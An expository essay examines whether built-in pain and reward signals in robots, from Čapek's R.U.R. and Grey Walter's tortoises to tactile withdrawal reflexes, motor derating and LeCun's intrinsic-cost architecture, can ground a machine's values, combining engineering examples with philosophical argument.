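# Built-in pain and reward signals in robots, and whether they can ground a machine's values

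## What pain and reward mean in a robot

Engineers can build a robot so that certain conditions of its own body, such as an overheated motor or a blow to the arm, count as bad for it from the moment it first runs. They can also make other conditions count as good, such as a charged battery or a person's praise. The signals that mark these conditions help protect the robot and, if it can learn, shape what it learns to do. Roboticists have borrowed the word "pain" for the bad signals. Since pain seems to lie close to the root of what animals care about, this raises the question of whether a robot with such signals has the beginnings of its own values.

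The idea of giving robots pain is as old as the word "robot", which the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced in a play published in 1920. Its robots are artificial workers made of synthetic flesh in a factory. In Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), a visitor named Helena Glory meets Dr Gall, the head of the factory's physiological department, who is making "pain nerves". He explains that the robots feel practically no bodily pain because their designer gave them too limited a nervous system. A robot will put its hand into a machine, break a finger or smash its head without minding. Gall wants to give them pain for "industrial reasons", as "an automatic protection against damage". When Helena asks whether this will make them happier, he says it will do the opposite, but that they will be technically more perfect.

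A little earlier in the same act, Helena asks Sulla, a robot typist, whether she knows what would happen to her in the dissecting room. Sulla knows that she would stop moving, but she would let it happen, because nothing in her makes her own destruction a reason to refuse.

Ten years later in Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921, translated by David Wyllie), Gall sticks a needle into Radius, a robot of a newer type, and Radius starts violently. With a robot army outside the house, Gall then confesses that three years earlier he secretly changed the "irritability" of a few hundred robots. Helena had begged him to give them souls, but he could alter only their physiology. He believes this change caused the revolt. Busman, the business manager, works out that there is only one altered robot for every million of the old kind, and he blames the number of robots instead. In the last act, one robot tells the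 only surviving human that "pain and horror" changed them from machines, and another adds that they have obtained a soul.

So Gall intervenes twice, with different motives. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes for a Skin-Covered Robot Arm*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) treat the two interventions as one when they suggest that pain and irritability could be how the robots began to care about their bodies and, ultimately, themselves. The line about pain and horror gives that reading some support. But Gall's confession concerns the irritability, and Busman doesn't think Gall's tinkering mattered at all.

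### One hot motor

A hypothetical wheeled robot carries parcels from the lower level of a warehouse to the upper one, using either a short, steep ramp or a long, gentle corridor. It has a thermometer on its drive motor and a sensor that measures the current the motor draws, which rises sharply when a wheel jams. It also has a camera that bright light can saturate, turning the whole image white. The robot starts climbing the ramp with a heavy load, and the motor gets hot.

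A sensor reading, say 95 degrees, is a number that is neither good nor bad in itself. Nociception starts when a circuit or line of code marks the reading as a sign of possible harm. In physiology, the term means detecting and encoding stimulation that could cause damage, whether or not anything is felt. Babayeva and colleagues use "artificial nociception" in this sense and distinguish it from subjective pain. They covered an industrial robot arm with ten pressure-sensing pads, and their software converts a rise in a pad's pressure into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. Small rises give a gain of 0 and large ones a gain of 1. The team chose the cut-off points by trial on that arm and skin, and they warn against treating them as equivalent to human pain thresholds.

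The quickest use for such a signal is to trigger a reflex, a fixed response that involves no learning or planning. When someone presses the arm hard enough, the controller interrupts the task, pulls the arm away, returns it to where it was and resumes. The wheeled robot might have a cut-out that stops the motor at 110 degrees. This protects the motor, but the robot doesn't learn from it, so the next day it will climb the same ramp with the same load and stall at the same spot.

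To do more than react by reflex, the robot needs a pain signal, meaning an internal signal that marks a state as bad for the robot and that other parts of the system can use. The term doesn't imply that the robot feels anything. *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network* (Feng and Zeng, 2022) makes a similar distinction between reflex and pain signal. It describes an earlier robot reflex system as only an avoidance response, and aims to give a small humanoid robot "robot pain" as an internal state. The network predicts what each sensor should report, given the state of the body and the action just taken, and compares the prediction with the actual reading. The underlying model adds up the squared differences. A sum of zero means the body is normal, and any sum above zero means injury and triggers the pain signal.

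Under this scheme, the wheeled robot could register pain with its motor at 60 degrees, well below any limit, if an easy run on a level floor should have left the motor at 40. This could catch a failing bearing early. But squaring the difference removes its sign, so a motor that ran cooler than predicted would also register as injured. Surprise overlaps with damage but isn't the same thing, so a designer who uses surprise as a proxy for damage will get some false alarms.

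In machine learning, reward is a number that scores the present moment for a learning system. However the designer computes the pain signal, it can enter learning as negative reward, or penalty. Suppose the designer gives the robot 10 points for each delivered parcel and takes away 1 point for every second the motor spends above 90 degrees. Glare and excess current would need their own penalties, with their own thresholds and weights. Both the reward for parcels and the penalty for heat are built-in signals because the designer set them before the robot started work. They would still count as built in if simulated evolution had set them instead.

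Reward scores only the present moment, and at the foot of the ramp the motor is still cool. The robot needs a forecast. The critic is the learned part of the system that predicts future reward or cost, and engineers call its output a value function. For a situation s it estimates

V(s) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward one second from now, r₂ the reward a second after that, and so on. E stands for the average over the ways things might go. The discount factor γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

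If γ is 0.99, a robot carrying a heavy parcel takes 20 seconds to climb the ramp, and its motor runs hot for the last eight. After discounting, the delivery adds about 8.2 points and the hot seconds subtract about 6.8, which leaves 1.4. The corridor takes a full minute but keeps the motor cool, so it is worth about 5.5. A robot that picks the option with the higher forecast therefore takes the corridor. With a light parcel, the motor stays cool on the ramp as well, so the ramp is worth 8.2 and the robot takes it instead, although the penalty for heat has not changed.

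At the last step, choice, it becomes natural to speak of goals. A goal is a state of the world that the robot's choices are organised to bring about or prevent. Getting the parcel upstairs looks like one. A value, in the philosophical sense, is narrower than a goal, because an agent pursues or avoids it for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The engineers' term "value function" is misleading here, because it refers to a forecast of reward, and a robot could have an excellent forecast without valuing anything.

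### Detection, signal and feeling

In everyday speech, "pain" covers the detection of possible damage, a signal that changes what the body does, and a feeling. When a person touches a hot stove, these happen so close together that one word is enough for all three. In a machine they are easy to separate. If software only records dangerous motor temperatures in a log nobody opens, the robot detects possible damage but doesn't change its behaviour. If the software also shuts off the motor when it overheats, or subtracts from the robot's reward, the robot has a signal that changes what it does. We can't tell from either addition whether the robot feels anything.

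In people, too, a hand can pull away from a hot stove whether or not its owner goes on to feel pain. The withdrawal reflex runs through the spinal cord and, as Babayeva and colleagues note in their review of the physiology, doesn't require the cortex. Likewise, Radius's jerk in Gall's needle test shows that something detects the needle and something moves the arm, but it can't show that the needle hurts.

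The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP, 2022) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles an experience that is. Researchers and clinicians widely use this definition. In its notes, IASP adds that pain is always personal, that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and that nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons.

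The wheeled robot's signal meets one part of this definition. It tracks actual or potential damage, if motor windings count as tissue. It also does a job that pain does. London Health Sciences Centre's *What is pain?* reproduces another of the notes, which states that pain "usually serves an adaptive role". But that role appears only in the note. The definition itself requires an unpleasant experience, and nothing in the path from thermometer to critic establishes one. A temperature reading can't establish that a robot is in pain, since even activity in sensory neurons isn't enough to establish that a person is.

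A robot's inability to report pain doesn't settle whether it can feel pain. According to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, a central change in the 2020 revision of the definition of pain was to drop wording that depended on a person's ability to describe the experience. The change removes one reason to deny that machines can feel pain, but it isn't evidence that they can.

Cohen, Weisman and Quintner argue in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the definition has trouble even with human patients. They object that it prescribes a link between pain and tissue damage but then allows cases that break the link, such as pain in a patient with no damage the clinician can find. In a robot, the damage is easy to find because the thermometer detects it, but there is no agreed way to look for the experience of pain.

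Feng and Zeng quote the association's definition at the start of their paper, then claim that their model gives robots a "human-like pain capacity". The model responds to injury and can learn the cues that go with it. Their claim is reasonable if it is about function, but it leaves out the "experience" that the definition includes. It is also disputed whether a machine would have to feel pain before pain could lead it to care about anyone else, but a robot can have a working pain signal without that dispute being settled.

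### Training and working life

Two robots can be designed with the same penalty for heat but differ in when it affects them. Most learning robots act through a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into actions, usually in the form of a neural network. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to raise the expected reward. Engineers can then freeze the policy by fixing the weights before they put the robot to work. After that, the robot may not compute reward at all, and the critic, the part that estimates future reward, is often left on the training computer. In other robots, the signal acts for as long as the robot operates, either because a controller responds to it immediately or because the learning never stops.

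Suppose the warehouse fits a better motor that runs safely at 130 degrees, and an engineer raises the limit in the code from 90 to match. The frozen robot still takes heavy parcels the long way round, because editing the penalty doesn't change the habit it produced. A robot that still learns could drop the habit, but only if it tries the ramp again and its critic learns that the penalty is gone. A reflex changes as soon as someone edits its limit, because it depends only on that limit.

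Robots in 2025 and 2026 usually combine learned policies with protective reflexes. Engineers generally train the policies in simulation, or on recordings of people performing the task, and deploy them with fixed weights. Some teams collect data from working robots and train again, but the robot normally receives the result as a software update and doesn't learn from each collision as it happens. The reflexes stay on all the time and don't learn. In the standard industrial use of the skin that Babayeva and colleagues worked with, the robot simply stops when the pads detect any collision. Their own more elaborate reflexes also run whenever the arm runs, and they respond the same way however many times the skin is pressed.

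Robots that keep learning from a pain signal during their working lives are still mainly research projects. Feng and Zeng's network has a mechanism for this kind of learning. If the robot sees a dangerous object just before an injury, the connection from that sight to the pain signal grows stronger, until the sight alone can trigger the signal. In most working robots, though, what people might call pain is two separate things: a reflex that acts immediately but produces no learning and, where the designers used one, a penalty that the robot learned from during training but no longer learns from.

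The designer of the wheeled robot built in a penalty for each second its motor spends above 90 degrees. Someone who watches the robot carry a heavy parcel down the long corridor might conclude that it wants to keep its motor cool, to avoid the ramp when loaded, or to keep a certain number from falling. On an ordinary day in that warehouse, all three goals predict the same route. What can we infer about a machine's goals from the signals its designer built in?

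## Reflexes that protect without learning

A machine that has only reflexes is the easiest to draw inferences about, because an engineer can trace everything it does from sensor to motor. A reflex has four parts: a trigger, which is the quantity a sensor measures; a threshold, which is the level at which the response begins; a response, which the designer fixes in advance; and priority over the robot's current task. The warehouse robot's thermal cut-out has all four, including priority, since it overrides the delivery.

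A reflex follows a fixed rule, but the movement it produces can vary. An arm may pull back further after a harder blow and still be acting by reflex, as long as the same blow in the same position has the same effect the hundredth time as the first.

### Walter's tortoises

The British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter showed two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949. He called them tortoises because each carried a shell. Each shell covered a photocell, a touch switch, two vacuum-tube amplifiers, and two motors, one to drive the front wheel and one to steer it. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) described the machine as "a model of elementary reflex behaviour".

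The photocell turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the wheel was driving. In the dark the steering motor ran all the time, and the tortoise looped slowly across the floor while the photocell swept the room. Moderate light stopped the steering and put the drive motor on full power, which sent the tortoise roughly towards the light. Bright light started the steering again at half speed, and the tortoise swerved away. A single sensor with two brightness thresholds therefore produced both approach and avoidance.

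A knock on the shell, or a steep slope that tilted it, closed the touch switch. This connected the amplifiers' output back to their input and turned them into an oscillator. The tortoise then alternated between steering hard while pushing gently and pushing hard while steering gently until it came free. While they oscillated, the amplifiers couldn't amplify the signal from the photocell, so even a bright lamp had no effect. The touch reflex took priority for this reason alone, without any part of the tortoise comparing the obstacle with the lamp.

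In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Holland attributes the tortoise's response to a low battery to a quirk of the circuitry. The amplifiers grew weaker as the batteries ran down. Walter built a hutch containing a charger and a 20-watt lamp. The lamp's light crossed the upper threshold and turned the tortoise away when its batteries were fresh, but not when they were weak, so a tortoise with weak batteries drove into the hutch. The charger held it there until the battery was full, after which the lamp would repel it again. Nothing in the tortoise measured its charge, whereas later designers built drives around a bodily quantity and its set point.

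Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever ran with complete success. Photographs show Elsie finding its way into the hutch. A 1950 newsreel shows it heading straight for the hutch, but Holland thinks someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the camera. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, if left alone, would run out of energy on the way. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and the replacement had no charger.

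Holland is just as careful with a photograph of Elsie circling a lamp at a distance. A typescript from Walter's institute describes this as a search for the best level of light rather than the most light. But Elsie could have traced the same path by approaching the lamp and repeatedly losing its aim, so the photograph doesn't show whether it was avoiding bright light or failing to reach it.

### Graded pain in a robot arm

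In *Robots could safeguard people from pain*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, the roboticist Sami Haddadin grants that stopping, a robot's usual reaction to a collision, sometimes makes sense. But a robot that stopped when it touched a hot stove would leave its hand there.

Haddadin and Johannes Kuehn presented an alternative at a robotics conference in Stockholm in 2016 and published it in a journal in 2017. They fitted a robot arm with a fingertip sensor that measured pressure and temperature. According to Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*, their software contained a model of skin tissue that converted force into a train of spikes once the force passed a threshold. A controller then classified the result as light, moderate or severe pain.

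With light pain, the arm retracted smoothly until the contact ended and then returned. With moderate pain, it retracted faster and further. With severe pain, it didn't retract, and the motors supplied just enough force to hold up the arm's weight, with some extra damping, so that anyone could push it aside. Kuehn and Haddadin reasoned that an arm in this state might already have damage that further movement would make worse, and that it needed help.

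The three classes, as Ackerman describes them, depend on force. Haddadin said in the later interview that the robot also withdrew its arm from hot or sharp objects, but didn't give the temperatures or the rule it followed. In the same interview, Kuehn described an experiment on human reflexes in which volunteers had to pull back from a slap on the hand without hitting an obstacle with their elbow. They withdrew differently when they expected the obstacle to hurt as well. Kuehn thought this kind of anticipation would be a big advantage for robots too. A robot would need some way to predict a collision, which a fixed threshold on a contact sensor doesn't provide.

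### A skin with its own path to the motors

Most robots send touch readings to a central computer, which works out a response and sends a command to the motors. Researchers led from Hong Kong have built a robotic skin that triggers a protective movement without central processing when pressure on it is intense or persistent. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced the work in December, when it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

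The skin converts pressure into electrical pulses. Harder pressure raises the pulse frequency, and the shape, size and duration of the pulses identify the sensor that sent them, as Jacobs explains in *Robots are getting neuromorphic skin that can feel pain*. This lets many sensors share one channel. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from the same university, reports a resolution of 10 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a one-gram object.

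The skin sends pulses from ordinary touch to the central processor. When pressure exceeds the pain threshold, it sends a high-voltage pulse directly to the motors, according to Mint's *Robots that feel pain?*. In tests, an arm covered with the skin recoiled from excessive pressure. Jacobs reports that the team based the threshold on the pressures that people usually find painful. This is an odd choice for a device meant to prevent damage to a robot, because the pressure that hurts a finger may be very different from the pressure that cracks a sensor. Where they differ, the reflex will fire too early or too late.

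The skin also detects damage to itself. Each sensor sends a pulse at intervals even when nothing touches it, and if the pulse stops, the system marks that patch as cut or disconnected. The Debrief's *Robots with Feelings* gives the interval as 75 to 150 seconds. If that figure is right, a cut could go unnoticed for a minute or two, whereas the pressure reflex takes milliseconds. That delay is probably acceptable, since a person has to replace the patch anyway. The system can still confuse touches that happen at the same time.

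Jacobs states that the skin's material senses only pressure and would need further processing layers to keep heat or chemical signals separate. New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn to feel physical harm?* also reports that it detects only mechanical stress, and the thesis mentions no temperature sensor. Some press reports give the impression that the skin reacts to heat too, but they mention heat only as a reason for wanting fast reflexes or as an analogy. Electronics For You (2026) introduces the skin by describing robots that meet "sharp, hot or harmful objects", and Mint compares its reflex to pulling a hand off a hot surface.

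Similarly, the New Zealand Press Association's *American Brain Expert's Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities* credited one of Walter's tortoises with instruments for measuring temperature and a dislike of "great heat and bright lights". But the sensors in Walter's published design are a photocell and a touch switch.

Other devices do respond to heat. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a sensor that produces a voltage from a difference in temperature. A servo motor moves a robot arm in a predetermined way only if the amplified voltage exceeds a threshold. An artificial skin from RMIT University in Australia responds when pressure, heat or cold reaches a painful level, according to The O&P EDGE's *New Electronic Skin Reacts to Pain Like Human Skin* (2020). The review *Bio‐Inspired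 Neuromorphic Sensory Systems from Intelligent Perception to Nervetronics* covers an artificial eye that responds to glare. It has a light sensor, a component that changes tint and a motorised eyelid, which together imitate the reflexes of the pupil and the cornea.

In November 2026, Łysoń reported in *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* ("Artificial skin begins to feel") on a Chinese robot hand whose skin makes it pull away from a needle, much as Radius jerked away from Dr Gall's. The same hand can pick up a fragile pencil lead half a millimetre thick, which it could not do if its skin triggered withdrawal at every contact.

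### Three ways to pull away

Once the skin detects a harmful press, a rule has to determine where the arm moves. In Prague, Babayeva and colleagues compared three such rules on their UR10e, a six-joint arm with ten skin pads. All three rules started from the same "pain gain".

The team based the shape of the gain on an earlier study of human withdrawal reflexes. In that study, shocks at one or two times a person's pain threshold produced no measurable movement. At three times the threshold the elbow bent by about 2.3 degrees, and at four times by about 6.5. The smaller movement is roughly 0.35 of the larger one, and the team used that ratio for the boundary between a mild and a strong response. If p is the rise in a pad's pressure in hectopascals (ordinary air pressure is about 1,013), the gain G is:

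- G = 0 when p is below 6
- G = 0.35 × s((p − 6)/6) when p is from 6 to 12
- G = 0.35 + 0.65 × s((p − 12)/8) when p is from 12 to 20
- G = 1 when p is 20 or more

The function s is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A pressure increase of 9 hectopascals gives a gain of 0.175, and an increase of 16 gives 0.675. The pieces meet at the boundaries, so a slightly harder press never makes the gain jump.

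The uniform rule uses little of this information. Any press above 6 hectopascals, anywhere on the arm, adds 20 degrees to the angle of the base joint, 35 to the shoulder, 73 to the elbow and 36.5 to the first wrist joint. These changes fold the arm towards its base.

The location-dependent rule imitates people. It multiplies each joint's maximum movement by the gain and by a weight that depends on where the press landed. The hardest press on the wrist pads turns the shoulder joint 42 degrees, the elbow about 117 and the wrist 73, while the base stays still. The same press on the shoulder pads turns the base 20 degrees, the shoulder 70, the elbow about 102 and the wrist about 7.

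The Cartesian rule, named for the coordinates of ordinary space, sets the motion of the pressed pad rather than the joint angles. It computes the joint speeds that will move the pad straight back from its own surface for half a second, at a speed proportional to the gain.

Fifteen people aged 20 to 51 tried all three rules, in varying order. The arm traced a figure of eight while a pad changed from blue to red, and the participant pressed the red pad with one finger. Each person spent about five minutes with each rule and pressed at least ten times.

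The uniform rule, which the team had included as a baseline, did best. Participants rated it significantly above the Cartesian rule for human-likeness, animacy and likeability, and above the location-dependent rule for human-likeness. When they had to choose one rule, it won "felt safest" by seven votes, and "most human-like" and "most natural" by one or two. The Cartesian rule won "most appropriate reaction to touch" by one vote, and the rule modelled on human reflexes did not win any category.

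Babayeva and colleagues think predictability explains the result. Participants said they could learn the uniform movement after a few presses, and that this made them feel safer. Some found the varied movements under the location-dependent rule lifelike, but others took the variety for uncertainty. In some positions, part of the arm came towards participants while another part withdrew. Participants found the Cartesian movement easy to understand but abrupt. The arm also looks so unlike a human one that people may not have recognised the human pattern in its movements.

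With fifteen participants, margins of one or two votes mean little. The lead on "felt safest" is more convincing, though the three rules scored almost the same on a separate scale for perceived safety. Neither measure shows whether a rule is actually safe. The uniform rule can push the pressed pad into whatever is pressing it, whereas the Cartesian rule always moves the pad away. The designers built in a response to pressure that usually leads away from harm, and the arm cannot detect when it doesn't.

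### Fuses, current limits and hot motors

The most common protective reflexes in robots are electrical, and few people would call them pain. A motor's winding produces heat in proportion to the square of the current through it. Suppose the wheeled robot has a 24-volt motor with a winding resistance of 0.5 ohms, and climbing the ramp takes 12 amps. The winding produces 0.5 × 12², or 72 watts, of heat. If a wheel jams, the motor stops turning and no longer generates the opposing voltage that normally limits the current. The current rises to 24 ÷ 0.5, or 48 amps, and the heat rises to 1,152 watts, sixteen times as much.

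A fuse is a thin strip of metal that carries the same current as the circuit it protects. When the current is too high, the strip melts before the wiring does and breaks the circuit. A slight overload may take minutes to melt it, while several times the rated current takes a fraction of a second. No current flows again until someone replaces the fuse.

A current limit is gentler. The electronics that drive the motor measure the current thousands of times a second and lower the voltage whenever the current reaches a maximum, say 20 amps. The jammed motor then produces 200 watts of heat instead of 1,152. Since a motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, the limit also caps how hard the robot can push against whatever has jammed it, such as a person's foot.

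Even 200 watts will overheat a small motor in time. Many controllers therefore lower the current limit as the motor gets hotter, which engineers call derating. If the limit falls steadily from 20 amps at 90 degrees to zero at 110, it is 10 amps at 100 degrees. Because a hotter motor gets less current, it produces less heat, and its temperature tends to settle where it loses heat as fast as it produces it.

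The robot needs 12 amps to climb the warehouse ramp with a heavy parcel, but the derating rule lowers the current ceiling below 12 amps once the motor passes 98 degrees. If this happens halfway up, the robot stalls, and without a brake it rolls back down. The rule protects the winding but doesn't account for the parcel or anyone standing at the bottom.

### Whether a fuse values its safety

A fuse has a reflex by the four-part definition. Current is the trigger, the level that melts the strip is the threshold, breaking the circuit is the response, and no task can override it. A thermostat has a trigger, a threshold and a response, but usually no other task to interrupt. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described still simpler machines, imaginary carts with sensors wired to their motors. Most readers find it hard not to see feelings in them.

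One of the carts has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and more light on a sensor speeds up the motor on the same side. If a lamp is on the cart's left, the left wheel turns faster and the cart veers right, away from the lamp. Braitenberg called this fear. If the wires cross, so that each sensor speeds up the opposite motor, the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it, which he called aggression. If the wires stay uncrossed but light slows the motors, the cart turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it, which he called love. The cart's response grows continuously with the light, so it doesn't even have a threshold.

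Having a protective function does not show that any of these machines values its own safety. A person's hand withdraws from a stove because the reflex helped their ancestors avoid injury, and a fuse melts because an engineer wanted to avoid fires. If the withdrawal is for the sake of safety, the melting seems to be too, but a thing can have a purpose without valuing it. A lock serves to keep thieves out, yet it is no worse off after a theft. The fuse is an especially poor candidate for valuing its own safety because it protects the wiring by destroying itself.

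The thermostat supports a better argument, because it corrects for disturbances. If someone opens a window, the heating stays on longer. In the notes that Holland published, Walter explained that the tortoise approaches a lamp by reducing its error step by step until it reaches a balance point. He named the thermostat and the ball-cock in a water tank as simpler examples of the same principle. A machine that reaches one state from many starting points, despite interference, does behave as though that state were its goal.

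How far a protective reflex amounts to having a goal depends on what happens when the response stops working. If an electrician connects a thermostat to a cooler by mistake, then on a cold morning it switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat keeps the cooler running. It has only one response and cannot detect that the response is making things worse. An agent that cared about the temperature would try something else, or at least stop. The thermostat has a goal only in a weak sense, and because it regulates the room, that goal doesn't involve its own safety. A derating controller does regulate the machine it belongs to, but it differs from the thermostat only in where someone put the thermometer.

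Braitenberg's frightened cart fails a similar test. It avoids light, so it will drive into a hot lamp in a dark housing and flee from a bright bulb that is harmless. Walter's tortoise entered the hutch when its amplifiers grew weak, usually because the battery was low, but a worn-out tube could have sent it in with a full charge. Both machines respond to the signal even when it does not correspond to the danger.

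Another argument against valuing, that a person can easily reverse the behaviour, is weaker than it looks. Swapping two wires turns Braitenberg's fear into aggression, and Walter noted that reversing the photocell's connections would reverse a tortoise's response to light. These reversals show that the behaviour depends on the wiring, which is presumably true of people as well. A brain injury can change what a person cares about, and nobody concludes that the person cared about nothing before.

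The stronger objection is that to value safety for its own sake, an agent needs at least some ability to treat other things as means to it. It might give up one way of staying safe when it found a better one, or accept a small injury to avoid a large one. A reflex links one signal to one response and contains nothing that could serve as an end. A defender could reply that valuing comes in degrees and that a reflex has the smallest possible amount. Evolution probably did build animals' concerns on top of reflexes, and it would be hard to say when caring began. But valuing could have developed gradually from none at all, so a reflex need not have any. Saying that a fuse values safety also doesn't help us predict anything about it that we couldn't already predict from its melting curve.

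Haddadin took the same view of his own robot, calling artificial pain "nothing more than a technical signal" and robots tools rather than living creatures. His argument isn't enough to settle the matter for every possible robot, but it fits a machine whose pain signal only selects one of three prepared movements. Łysoń similarly remarks that damage to a robot's casing is a problem for the service technician rather than for the robot.

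People's impressions are unlikely to settle the matter. In the Prague study, the rule that used the least information about the touch received the highest ratings for animacy and human-likeness. Observers may well be most inclined to see a flinching robot arm as a creature protecting itself when its reflex is crudest.

A designer can give a robot many reflexes, but has to decide beforehand which takes priority. If the cut-out that stops a hot motor must be overridden when the robot is on a ramp with someone standing below, the designer has to write that exception, and then another for when the motor is about to catch fire. To weigh a hot motor against a late parcel or a blinded camera in situations the designer didn't list, the robot needs to measure all three on a common scale.

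## How heat, glare and current become one cost

A motor's heat is measured in degrees, its current in amps, and glare as a share of the camera's image. To put them on one scale, engineers usually convert each to a cost, a number that counts against whatever the robot gains by acting. The designer has to decide which quantities to measure, at what reading harm begins, how steeply the cost rises from there, and how to combine the costs.

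### From three readings to one number

A sensor rarely measures harm directly. A motor burns out when the insulation on its winding fails, but a thermometer on the casing warms up later than the winding does. High current can mean a jammed wheel or only a heavy parcel. Glare stops the robot from seeing where it is going, though it usually does the camera no lasting damage, so the designer measures the share of the image that has turned completely white.

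The next two choices fix a curve for each reading. Suppose the designer drops the earlier penalty for seconds above 90 degrees and writes three rules instead, with hypothetical numbers:

- Heat cost = (T − 60)/30, when the motor's temperature T is above 60 °C
- Glare cost = (s − 0.2)/0.8, when the saturated share s of the image is above 0.2
- Current cost = (I − 8)/4, when the current I is above 8 amps

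Each cost is zero below its threshold. The heat cost reaches 1 at 90 degrees, the glare cost when the whole image is white, and the current cost at 12 amps, which is the current the robot needs on the ramp with a heavy parcel. The glare cost can't exceed 1, but the other two can. If a wheel jams and the motor's electronics hold the current at 20 amps, the current cost is 3.

The designer starts the cost at 60 degrees to give the robot a reason to change its plans before the motor is damaged, though this also penalises some harmless work. Increasing the cost in a straight line is another simplification. By an engineering rule of thumb, winding insulation lasts half as long for every ten degrees hotter it runs, so a cost that tracked wear would curve upwards.

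Now the robot carries a medium parcel up the ramp towards a sunlit window. Its motor is at 75 degrees and draws 10 amps, and 60% of the image is white. The heat cost is 15/30, the glare cost 0.4/0.8 and the current cost 2/4, so each is 0.5. The designer multiplies each cost by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 2 for heat, 0.5 for glare and 4 for current:

total cost = 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.25

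If the robot incurs this penalty once per trip and the delivery earns 4 points, it gains 0.75 points by going and nothing by staying, so it drives through the heat, the glare and the high current. For a delivery worth 3 points, it would stay at the bottom.

Choosing the weights takes most of the judgement. Here, a unit of current cost counts eight times as much as a unit of glare cost, and no sensor can show whether that is right. The designer could work out the weight for heat from the price of a new motor. The weight for glare is harder to set, because driving half-blind for a few seconds is harmless in an empty aisle but could badly hurt someone standing in it. The right weights also depend on how often the robot counts the cost. If it counted 3.25 points for every second of a 20-second climb, the total would be 65 points, and the robot would never deliver anything.

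Adding the costs assumes that the severity of each harm doesn't depend on the other readings. But current heats the motor, so the robot is penalized for the current now and for the resulting heat a little later. Glare also makes a high current more dangerous, because a robot that can't see may be pushing against someone's foot, and a simple sum doesn't account for this. If the designer counted only the largest of the three weighted costs, which here is 2, the robot would have no reason to avoid heat or glare as long as the cost for current was higher.

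### Prices and limits

Each of these costs is a price, because the robot will pay it if the reward is large enough. For each possible action a, the robot estimates the reward R(a) and the costs c₁, c₂ and c₃. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, it picks the action with the largest value of

R(a) − [w₁c₁(a) + w₂c₂(a) + w₃c₃(a)]

Under a limit, the robot first discards every action that would push a cost above its maximum, L. It then picks

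the largest R(a) among actions with c₁(a) ≤ L₁, c₂(a) ≤ L₂ and c₃(a) ≤ L₃

The reward doesn't affect which actions the robot discards. If the limit on heat cost is 0.3, which corresponds to 69 degrees, the robot discards the trip at 75 degrees whether the parcel earns 4 points or 4,000.

A penalty fails to protect the robot when the reward is bigger than the designer expected. Suppose the warehouse adds an urgent parcel worth 50 points. With the same glare and current, the reward exceeds the total penalty at any motor temperature below about 776 degrees, and the motor would fail before it got that hot. To make the heat penalty at 90 degrees exceed 50 points, the designer would have to set the weight for heat above 50. But then the heat penalty alone would outweigh an ordinary 4-point delivery from about 62 degrees, and the robot would hardly move.

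A robot with a motor limit of 69 degrees has no reason to prefer a motor at 40 degrees to one at 68, so it may spend the whole day just under the limit. If the motor reaches 72 degrees halfway up the ramp, every action, whether driving on, reversing or holding still against the slope, may leave it above 69 for a while, and the formula can't select one. The designer has to add a rule for this case, such as choosing the action that exceeds the limit least, which brings back a comparison of costs. The limit also applies when breaking it would be right, such as when the robot could save someone from a runaway cart by overheating its motor for a few seconds.

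Limits on future readings also depend on how accurate the forecast is. Any trip carries some chance that a wheel will jam, so a robot that had to be certain of staying under 12 amps could never set off. The designer can instead limit the chance of exceeding 12 amps to, say, one trip in 10,000, but has to choose that number too.

A robot can have both a penalty and a hard limit. The warehouse robot's planner can penalize heat from 60 degrees upwards, while a cut-out still stops the motor at 110. The planner can't override the cut-out, however valuable the parcel is.

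### LeCun's hard-wired cost and learned critic

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher then at Meta, argues for giving a robot an objective instead of programming its behaviour. He thinks an objective is easier to write, and that a robot can still pursue it when unexpected conditions would defeat a fixed routine. He proposes a complete agent organised around one cost, but this is a position paper and the agent had not been built.

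The agent's cost for a state s of the world has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures how bad the current state is. It is hard-wired, and LeCun holds that neither learning nor outside interference may change it. For a robot, its terms would include "external force overloads, dangerous electrical, chemical, or thermal environments", excessive power consumption and low energy reserves. LeCun puts "pain" and "hunger" in quotation marks when he applies them to these measurements. Heat and current are on his list, but glare isn't. He would also allow terms that motivate a legged robot to stand up, or any robot to seek human company and praise.

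TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. It learns from a memory that stores states with their times and intrinsic costs. Suppose the warehouse robot stands at the foot of the ramp with a heavy parcel and a cool motor, and 15 seconds later its intrinsic cost is 2. Given the earlier state, the critic predicts, say, 0.5. Training then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error, (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25. After many such pairs, the critic predicts a high cost when the robot is at the foot of the ramp with a heavy parcel, even though the motor is still cool.

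To choose an action, the agent also needs a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of its actions. The agent proposes a sequence of actions, runs it through the world model, and adds up the cost of the predicted states. It then changes the sequence to lower the total. Every part of the system is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to any action would change the cost and doesn't have to try alternatives at random. When it has a good sequence, it carries out the first action or first few, looks at the world again and makes a new plan.

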